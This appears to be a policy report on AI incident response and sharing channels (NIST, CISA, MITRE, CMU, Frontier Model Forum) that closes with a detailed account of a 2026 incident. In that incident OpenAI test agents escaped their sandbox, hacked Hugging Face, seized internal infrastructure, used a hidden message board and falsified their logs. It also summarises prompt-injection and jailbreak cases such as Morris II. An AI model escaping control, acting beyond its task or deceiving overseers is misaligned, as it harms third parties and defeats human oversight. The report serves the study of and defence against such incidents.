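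Shutting down an agent also has drawbacks. Saul described a choice between stopping the agent in the middle of a task, returning to an earlier version of the model, and cutting off a store of documents that other systems rely on. If the agent is halfway through paying a month's invoices, stopping it may leave some suppliers unpaid and others at risk of being paid twice. He advised companies to prepare for these decisions and to include machine-learning engineers in their tabletop exercises, because many of these engineers have never taken part in an incident response.

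### Information held by suppliers

The company that discovers an incident may not have the records it needs. A business might buy its email assistant from a reseller, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers using another firm's model. Each supplier may hold part of the evidence, and the model's developer may be the only one able to change it. Workshop participants wanted contracts to require suppliers to report incidents, preserve evidence and allow audits, with an agreed channel for communication.

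Such clauses could also make the EU's reporting duty more effective. A developer's deadline under the Code of Practice starts only when it learns that its model was involved in an incident, and a contract could require customers to tell the developer promptly. But small customers may have to accept whatever terms a large AI developer offers.

If an agent leaves its test environment and enters a third party's network, the victim has no contract that entitles it to notification. At the workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University recommended a federal incident database with mandatory disclosure, which could cover these cases. NIST cannot make disclosure mandatory through its voluntary guidance.

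### Attacks on one side, misuse and malfunction on the other

NIST has divided its future work in two, following the distinction Raunak and Cihon drew in their opening slides. The workshop's group discussions followed the same division.

| | Attacks on AI | Misuse and malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Somebody compromises an AI system | Somebody uses an AI system to do harm, or the system fails |
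| Examples | Theft of a model; poisoned training data; tampering with a supplier's hardware or software | Help with a biological weapon; false output; a model that finds a way to score well without doing its task |
| Scope of the work | Cybersecurity | Harm, particularly to national security and public safety |
| Possible place in NIST's main guide | Part A | Part B |

A separate workstream for misuse and malfunction matters because a secure system can still do harm. A security team investigating the badly trained diagnostic model from earlier sections would find no intruder and might close the case. Guidance on expelling hackers would be of little use to the hospital, which needs doctors to review past scans and contact patients, or to the developer, which may have to withdraw the model.

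The division also affects how soon guidance is likely to arrive. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's advice on incident response back to 1991, with the latest revision in 2025. Part A can build on that work and on an existing community of response teams, while Part B has no comparable foundation. NIST has set no deadlines for any of the documents it plans. The focus on national security and public safety may also exclude incidents such as a hiring tool rejecting women, no matter how many applicants are affected.

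Some incidents will not fit neatly on either side. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, argued at the workshop that misuse can be a security matter. In his slides, he says that a hosted model fulfilling a request it is not supposed to fulfil is a security incident. On this view, a criminal who tricks a commercial chatbot into writing malicious software has defeated a security control. If the criminal instead downloads a model without safeguards and makes the same request, there is no control to defeat, and the case is misuse alone, even if the resulting software is identical.

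Responders therefore need a way to pass a case from one team to the other, or to work on it together. NIST's plans include a separate document on agents that go beyond their task during training and testing. The ten practices of October 2026 cover that subject and build on the workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are the workshop's clearest practical result so far.

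### What a rehearsal can show

CISA's exercises could test whether people knew whom to call, understood one another's terms and had a secure way to exchange information. What participants learned becomes less useful as people change jobs, and CISA has lost many of its staff since 2024. The exercises also concentrated on outside attacks on AI systems, so they did not settle who should lead when a developer's own agent causes the damage.

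The exercises provide much weaker evidence about whether a company would report an incident against its own interests. The companies in Reston had volunteered, and many supplied a favourable quotation for CISA's press release. In a real case, lawyers and executives may spend weeks deciding what to disclose. An executive of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach in 2026. An exercise cannot reveal a delay like this if everyone in the room hears about the incident at the same time.

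A rehearsal of a single incident, like the one CISA described in June 2024, does not test how well the system copes with several at once. If a flaw in popular agent software affected 40 companies on one day, CISA would have to decide which of them to help first. The few specialists helping those companies might also be advising the White House and answering foreign governments.

A more demanding exercise could test some of this. The organisers could give the facts to only one company and ask its actual lawyers to decide what to report and when. They could add a second incident before participants had contained the first, or start at night without notice. Companies would probably agree to this only if the results stayed anonymous, but the organisers could still publish how long each step took.

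Participants in the NIST workshop recommended tabletop exercises about failures of AI agents, and NIST says they could help its planned community of practitioners decide what to work on first. Studying real incidents would provide stronger evidence than exercises. According to ExecutiveGov, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, which might make companies more willing to talk to it about their mistakes.

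## Voluntary exchanges: MITRE, Carnegie Mellon and the Frontier Model Forum

A federal board to investigate AI incidents is still a proposal, but companies can already share accounts of incidents and flaws voluntarily. MITRE opened an exchange in October 2024 that accepts reports from anyone. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs a response team for AI security, and six large technology companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. MITRE and the Forum keep what they receive confidential, which may encourage companies to share but makes it hard to tell how much they do.

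### Reporting an incident to MITRE

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does security research with large companies, launched the AI Incident Sharing initiative on 2 October 2024. In its launch statement, MITRE (2024) invited information about "attacks or accidents" that involve AI systems. This is broader than the definition in CISA's playbook. If an agent deleted a database by mistake, its operator could tell MITRE without first deciding whether the agent had permission.

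The company whose email assistant sent customer files to a stranger would start with a form on a public website. Christina Liaghati, who leads MITRE's work on AI security, said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* that MITRE deliberately required few fields. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of information that help other defenders: the AI components affected, the wider system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The company could name the assistant and its model, describe the customers whose files leaked, give the sender's address and say that an alert about outgoing files had revealed the leak.

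MITRE modelled the report's structure on STIX 2.1, a standard machine-readable format for describing cyber threats. If the company included the wording of the hidden instruction, another organisation could in principle load that wording directly into its own mail filter.

The report then goes into a protected database under a data-sharing agreement, according to slides by Liaghati and Baker (2024). MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with a group of trusted contributors. It promises to consider companies that submit reports for membership of that group, but its launch statement gives no criteria. IT Brew, by contrast, describes membership as something companies receive in exchange for a report.

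Members receive anonymised data about real incidents. MITRE also wants to show them trends across many reports, so that a bank, for example, could see which attacks on AI were becoming common before choosing its defences. The dashboard for these trends was still "notional" when Liaghati and Baker presented their slides after the launch. They were also looking for organisations to test the submission system and say what information they would want to receive.

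MITRE does not commit in these descriptions to helping a company during an incident. The firm with the email assistant could warn others through the exchange and might later learn from their reports, but it would have to contain the leak itself or find help elsewhere. MITRE does have relevant experience with other organizations' failures. It runs CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, on CISA's behalf. It also runs a database that the aviation industry uses to share safety information.

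### The catalogue of attacks behind the exchange

The exchange grew out of ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue whose terms CISA asks companies to use in their reports. ATLAS sorts attacks on AI by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, and by technique, the method used to reach it. By November 2025 it had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI. It also lists defences and contains case studies that break an attack into steps.

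In one case study, two people in China deceived a facial-recognition system to get into a local government's tax system. Liaghati and Baker's slides describe four steps, and the right-hand column below adds a question each step raises for a company with a similar identity check.

| Stage | What the attackers did | What another company could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the equipment | Modified a cheap phone so that it presented a fake video feed | Can our system tell a live camera from a substituted one? |
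| Preparing the disguise | Used black-market photos to make crude videos of a head turning and eyes and mouth opening and closing | Would these videos pass our test for a live person? |
| Getting past the check | Registered accounts with the victims' details and the fake videos | Should a face be enough to open an account? |
| Profiting | Sent invoices through the tax system for a shell company and stole $77 million | Would we notice a new account that behaved like this? |

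Setting out the whole attack is useful partly because it raises questions that have nothing to do with AI, like the last one. A company that cannot make its facial recognition reliable may still be able to stop the theft at a later step.

Another case study, Morris II, closely resembles the email assistant case. A malicious email contains an instruction that an AI assistant picks up while gathering context for a reply. The assistant leaks personal information and copies the instruction into its automatic replies, which can then infect other assistants. Liaghati and Baker classify it as an exercise because it was a demonstration, not a criminal attack. The company could still learn from it that its own leak might have spread to the people its assistant wrote to.

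ATLAS is much less useful for accidents. Its tactics describe what an adversary wants, so a diagnostic model that misses tumours because of poor training has no obvious place in it. MITRE's exchange can accept a report of such a failure, but members have no similar catalogue for comparing it with other failures.

### Who worked with MITRE

The exchange was part of a research project called Secure AI, which began in June 2024 and was followed by a second phase in 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists the participants in the second phase.

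| Type | Partners at launch, 2024 | Participants in the 2025 phase |
|---|---|---|
| Security companies | AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank, Standard Chartered |
| Technology, industrial and telecommunications companies | Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft, Verizon Business | Fujitsu, Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon Business |
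| Consultancies | Booz Allen Hamilton | Booz Allen Hamilton, Sopra Steria |
| Healthcare | HCA Healthcare | HCA Healthcare |
| Industry bodies | Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC | None |

Each list has 16 names, and ten organisations appear on both. Microsoft is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum on either list, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon are on neither. The six organisations new to the list in 2025 were banks, security firms, a consultancy and an industrial group.

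The partners are therefore mostly organisations that use AI or defend other organisations that use it. They are well placed to notice an incident, and several have exchanged threat information for years. But they often cannot explain why a model misbehaved, and they cannot retrain it. MITRE has publicly named the project's partners but not the members of the trusted group, so developers may have joined that group or submitted reports.

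### What the second phase produced

In its accounts of the programme, MITRE does not say how many incidents companies have submitted or how many organisations it has admitted to the trusted group. Most of the output it does report went into the public catalogue.

In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) set four aims for the second phase: expanding ATLAS, speeding up incident sharing, writing reproducible vulnerability reports, and giving defenders scripts for imitating attacks. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 new defences and over 20 new case studies. MITRE had gone from two major ATLAS updates a year to monthly updates. The team had also written code that imitates attacks on company chatbots but had not yet released it.

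The results are less clear on incident sharing. Cunningham and Dotter do not mention the confidential exchange. They describe a first "Rapid Response Report", part of a new process for analysing major AI security events quickly, and easier ways for outsiders to propose additions to ATLAS. Both could help defenders, but neither shows that companies were sending MITRE incidents in confidence. The exchange may have continued quietly, but there was no public evidence in late 2026 of how active it was.

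The new case studies cannot replace the missing count, because ATLAS draws on public attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers. Twenty new case studies could come from 20 confidential reports or from none. They are good evidence that certain attacks work and of how defenders might interrupt them, but they do not show how often the attacks happen, how many companies reported one, or whether any member of the trusted group received a warning in time to use it.

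### Carnegie Mellon's response team

The Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. It became partly operational that August and fully operational in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, so it predates both MITRE's exchange and CISA's playbook. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes its job as analysing and responding to threats and incidents, and researching how to do both better.

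The team follows the rules and structure of an ordinary computer security team. One part responds to incidents, and another monitors developments in AI security. It also has tools for discovering vulnerabilities and a framework for managing them. It concentrates on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use or are interested in, and works with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. Hospitals and small businesses are therefore not its main concern, although a flaw in a widely used model would affect them too.

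AISIRT uses "vulnerability" broadly to cover ordinary software bugs, weaknesses that let an attacker mislead a model, and flaws that allow an attack to combine the two. The email assistant had a weakness that let an attacker mislead it. If an attacker used that weakness to obtain a password and then exploited a bug in the company's file server, the attack would combine both.

People can also reach the team through FLARE-AI, a newer system that collects reports of AI flaws and can pass them to VINCE, the disclosure platform that Gold Eagle also uses. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT then review each report and, if it warrants disclosure, contact the affected developers, vendors and integrators. This could save a lot of time when one flaw affects several products. A researcher who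 found a prompt that defeated the safeguards of five companies' models could file one report, and the coordinator could work out whom to tell.

### When nobody agrees that there is a flaw

Coordinated disclosure works best when the maker of a product accepts that something is wrong with it. ShadowRay, an attack that MITRE added to ATLAS in 2024, shows what can happen when the maker does not. It targeted Ray, software that many companies use to run AI workloads across groups of computers. One of Ray's interfaces did not check whether the person starting a job had permission to do so. Security scans left this out because of a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature.

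Unknown attackers used the interface for seven months to steal sensitive information and run cryptocurrency software on computers that other people were paying for. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time. Liaghati and Baker put the impact at more than $1 billion as of March 2024 and thought the figure had since risen. Their slides list database passwords, access tokens for other services and private messages among the data exposed.

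CERT/CC can publish without the vendor's agreement, but publication alone would not have settled whether Ray's users had to act. An automated scanner that relied on the vendor's assessment would still have reported that they were safe.

Such disputes are likely to be more common with models than with other software. A developer could reasonably say that an email assistant is meant to follow instructions in documents, and that customers should restrict what it can open. The customer could reply that an assistant shouldn't follow instructions from strangers. They could both be right, in which case the most useful disclosure would tell users how to limit the damage without waiting for anyone to accept blame.

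### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections.

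The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of the attackers and their methods
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or operate autonomously

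The third category is unusual because it covers what a developer learns from testing its own model, when there has been no attack and no harm. A discovery that a model can help design a pathogen falls outside both CISA's playbook and the EU's definition of a serious incident, but a company could share it with competitors under this category. The warning could matter a great deal to them, since models from different developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another.

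The agreement has no separate category for incidents. If an agent escaped from a test, its developer could share information about the weakness the agent exploited or the autonomy it displayed. But the agreement is voluntary, and the published terms set no deadline for sharing. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, the Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, which the Forum set out in an issue brief from the same month. A company that received a collection of jailbreaks could use them to test its model, train it to refuse similar requests, improve its monitoring or prepare its incident response plans. It could not use them to make its product more attractive in other ways. These limits matter because the members are direct competitors, and a detailed account of one company's safeguards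 might reveal how its model works.

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Competitors can read a public report, but a private call before publication gives them time to check their own models.

### How the companies have used it

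In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The update gave no figures or individual cases. The May brief adds that the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it also gives no example.

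The best-documented use involves a different problem, adversarial distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information about it through the Forum. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one, which can cost much less than building a comparable model from scratch. The companies accused Chinese competitors of doing this in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the fuller version of the report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

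The safety argument for this work is that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. One person familiar with the findings said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in lost profit a year. The case therefore shows that the channel works when sharing protects the sender's business, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would use it to admit that its agent had broken into somebody else's network.

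Bloomberg's sources said that even on distillation, the companies limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Two months earlier, the Forum had said that its legal arrangements ensured antitrust compliance. Both accounts may be accurate if the arrangements work by keeping the companies away from legally doubtful subjects. The Forum's executive director, in his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), called for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted the government to explain when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public.

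All six members had joined the agreement by the time he testified on 4 June. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members. The Forum had announced in February that it would try sharing information with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still working on this and exploring what it could share with governments. Until the Forum shares with other developers, a warning that circulates among its members may not reach those whose models have the same flaw.

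### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know the agreement mainly through what the Forum publishes. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications: the announcement, the progress update and the May brief. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The brief has since explained the permitted uses, but outsiders still cannot tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, how quickly, or what changed as a result.

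Public databases have the opposite strengths. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. In 2025 it was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Anyone can look up an entry and read the articles behind it. But the monitor does not take confidential reports or help anyone respond to an incident, and it misses incidents that the press has not reported.

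Automation also affects the quality of the entries. In the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-generated explanation classifies the July 2026 breach as an AI incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. Calling Hugging Face critical infrastructure is debatable, since it is a platform for sharing AI models, not a power grid or a hospital. The OECD labels the explanation as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view. A researcher who used these classifications to count attacks on critical infrastructure could still get a misleading total.

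The AI Incident Database relies more on human judgement. Before adding an event, contributors must be able to say what happened and to whom, and believe that the harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without AI. They also check whether the database already covers the event, so that they do not count ten articles about one event as ten incidents. Near misses qualify if a source describes a credible chain of events that almost led to harm.

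| | Who can submit | Who sees the details | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's exchange | Anyone | MITRE; trusted members see an anonymised version | Members can use the data to improve their defences |
| CERT/CC and AISIRT | People who find flaws, including through FLARE-AI | Reviewers and affected companies, until disclosure | Coordinators arrange disclosure where warranted |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members | The members | Members can strengthen their own models and safeguards |
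| OECD monitor | Nobody in confidence; it collects news articles | Everyone | Automated classification, with no response |

Several of these channels could receive reports about the same incident without anyone linking them. The company with the email assistant might tell MITRE about the leak, a researcher might report the underlying weakness to CERT/CC, and the model's developer might share the hidden instruction with the Forum. Each recipient would have information useful to the others. The Forum says it wants its system to work with other channels for sharing and reporting, but it has not announced a link with MITRE's exchange or VINCE.

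### Whether confidentiality is worth the cost

Confidentiality makes sense for most of what these exchanges handle. The Forum argues in its May brief that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to comply with such duties and so benefit from keeping them narrow, but the concern is realistic. A safety engineer may hesitate to mention an odd result to a competitor if the company's lawyers must then notify a regulator.

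Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will take part, as NASA's little-used rail programme shows, and it keeps outsiders from finding out whether a scheme has failed. The public accounts could look the same as they do now if MITRE had received two incidents in two years, or if the Forum's members shared jailbreaks but never mentioned their own agents' escapes. Governments might then assume that a working channel existed and put off creating one. Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before building new ones, but they need some evidence of how well those channels work to judge that advice.

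The exchanges could disclose more and still protect the people and companies that report. MITRE could publish an annual total of submissions without identifying anyone, because it accepts them from any organisation. It could also publish the average time it takes to turn a report into a warning. A count from the Forum might point to one of its six members, so an independent auditor could instead read the records under a duty of confidentiality and publish an opinion on whether members share serious problems promptly.

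Some researchers would combine voluntary and mandatory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes a mandatory scheme for defined incidents alongside a voluntary one. Turri (2026) makes a similar case in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, her slides for the NIST workshop. Besides the mandatory federal database, she recommends a channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures in detail without fear of reprisals. Investigators could check the mandatory reports against a company's records, and the other channel could bring in accounts that the company would never have filed.

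Turri also suggests registering AI systems before anything goes wrong. If a register listed the model inside each company's email assistant, a coordinator who learned of one leak could quickly find the other companies at risk. Neither MITRE's members nor the Forum's could assemble that list alone, because customers know which products they use and developers know which models they have sold.

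## Who was told in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and told the public. Four days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face where the agents had come from. The two companies and the specialists they hired handled most of the response, although several of the bodies described in earlier sections were already accepting reports.

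### The order in which people found out

The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with the technical report and blog posts that OpenAI later published.

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent in a training run reaches the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's security responders |
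| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its internal store of software packages, and repairs it | JFrog, which makes the software |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face contains the intrusion | Law enforcement, then the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | Neither company yet knows that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
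| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's security responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI says that its agents also used four accounts on other services | The public; OpenAI says it is notifying the services directly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

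Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack five days after the agents first broke in and three days after they stopped. It did not yet know whose model had attacked it, and it asked users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its own role nine days after the first break-in, but only one day after the 19 July alert.

The companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and tokens among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), gives the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August.

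### Where the published dates disagree

Accounts differ on when the attack began. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) puts the agents' escape between 11 and 13 July, while The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* puts both the escape and the hack in late July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July but only about two and a half days inside its systems.

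According to OpenAI's log, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, broke into another company's online application on 9 July and first obtained Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July. The breach of Hugging Face therefore began that day, and the public learned who was behind it in late July.

When OpenAI realised it was responsible is a more sensitive question. Security Affairs, citing *Reuters*, reports that unnamed sources said staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI says that nothing connected Sunday's alert to Hugging Face at first, and that it found the link on Monday 20 July. Both accounts could be true if staff noticed strange behaviour at the weekend and understood it a day later. The later date is better documented, because the link depended on what Hugging Face said about the stolen credentials. However, a later date also benefits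 OpenAI by making its notice to Hugging Face look faster.

Reuters also reported that the companies did not discuss the breach until about 20 July. They had already been in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI enquired about its own data.

Less detail is available about reports to law enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already told the FBI about the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch. On the same day, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) said it was unclear whether and when this had happened, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face's notice partly resolves the question, because it is dated 16 July and mentions a report to law enforcement agencies, but it does not name them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was not known whether Hugging Face would withdraw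 its complaint now that it had an explanation.

### Who investigated, and what they left out

Hugging Face did the first analysis itself, with outside forensic specialists. It tried to use AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. OpenAI gave the company access to models with fewer restrictions on security work only after the intrusion was over. A response team with an agreement to use such models could have helped sooner.

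OpenAI investigated its own side with the security company CrowdStrike and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

Fortune says METR and Redwood were asked to examine the period from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says the period was 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local is probably right about the review as a whole, since its dates match its count and it describes the terms in more detail. Fortune may have been referring to the main phase of the attack.

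Under either version the review stopped on 13 July, so it did not cover the week in which Hugging Face published its notice and OpenAI traced the agents. It also did not cover the signs that OpenAI staff had seen in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures. They could establish that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and some 700 joined the attack, but not who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

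Most of the evidence about who was told comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of its response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of that communication in late May. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day after reporting the flaw to JFrog, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

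California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which could obtain internal messages that the researchers did not study.

### What the new institutions did

There is no public record of CISA or its partnership JCDC taking part in the response, though they may have. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities could include CISA, CAISI or several other agencies. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no public body.

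On 31 July the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. The letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) and signed by members of both parties, cites OpenAI's blog and press reports as its sources. If a fuller account existed at CISA by then, either CISA had not passed it to these members or they chose not to mention it.

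CISA's clearest documented contribution came three months later, when it helped lead work on federal guidance for preventing another escape (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

MITRE is connected to the case indirectly, through CVE, the public list of software flaws that it runs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes, each with a CVE number. This shows that the people who had to repair the software were told about the flaws, but not that anyone told MITRE about the agents. A report to MITRE's confidential incident exchange would leave no public trace, so it is not known whether anyone used it in this case. OpenAI (2026), the company's first disclosure, mentions UK AISI only to cite the institute's earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one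 of the models involved.

Other organisations warned the wider world, mostly by passing on what Hugging Face had published. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, issued a bulletin on 21 July titled *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated incident monitor, is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI revealed its role. Neither added to the investigation, but ThaiCERT's bulletin shows that an ordinary response team could handle the event by issuing a normal security warning.

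The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published advice for security chiefs in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face's notice. Hugging Face and several hundred of the Alliance's members contributed, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). A private organisation thus carried out one of the seven functions of a response team, spreading lessons from an incident.

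### Testing the breach against two definitions

The table compares the case with each clause of CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident and of California's four kinds of critical safety incident, to test whether these new definitions would have covered it.

| Clause | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **CISA:** actual or imminent danger | Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers | Fits |
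| **CISA:** "without lawful authority" | Hugging Face had not agreed to any test | Fits |
| **CISA:** to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Agents copied private data and source code, and altered a private code repository | Fits |
| **CISA:** of an AI system, a system it enables or creates, or information on them | The servers processed datasets that people use to build and test AI | Disputable |
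| **California:** tampering with model weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was reported hurt | Fails |
| **California:** harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage above $1 billion | Fails |
| **California:** loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was reported hurt | Fails |
| **California:** deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents falsified parts of their activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

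Whether this incident fits CISA's definition depends on the definition's last clause. Hugging Face serves AI developers, and the agents were trying to get the answers to an AI test. But a server that processes datasets is ordinary software, so a strict reader could call this an AI attack on a conventional computer system.

OpenAI's own network fits the definition more easily on this point. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a cluster of computers that OpenAI used to run its models' test environments. It is less clear that they acted without lawful authority, because OpenAI had instructed the models to hack as part of the test. But it had not instructed them to take over the cluster, so the definition probably still applies. If so, OpenAI could have filed a report about its own systems under the playbook, whether or not Hugging Face's qualified.

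The incident does not meet California's first three categories because of the harm they require. For catastrophic risk, the type of event is close to what the legislature had in mind, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the scale is far too small. The largest figure in the public discussion is the $100 million of computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide for cyber defence. That figure is a request, not an estimate of damage, and is only a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

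The provision on deception is harder to dismiss. Mission Local, drawing on METR's findings, reports that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their logs. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. Some of the earlier messages also date from training. OpenAI has publicly called the incident a "warning shot", which makes it hard to rule out confidently that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

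The state did not take this view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Mission Local's article does not explain how the Office dealt with the provision on deception.

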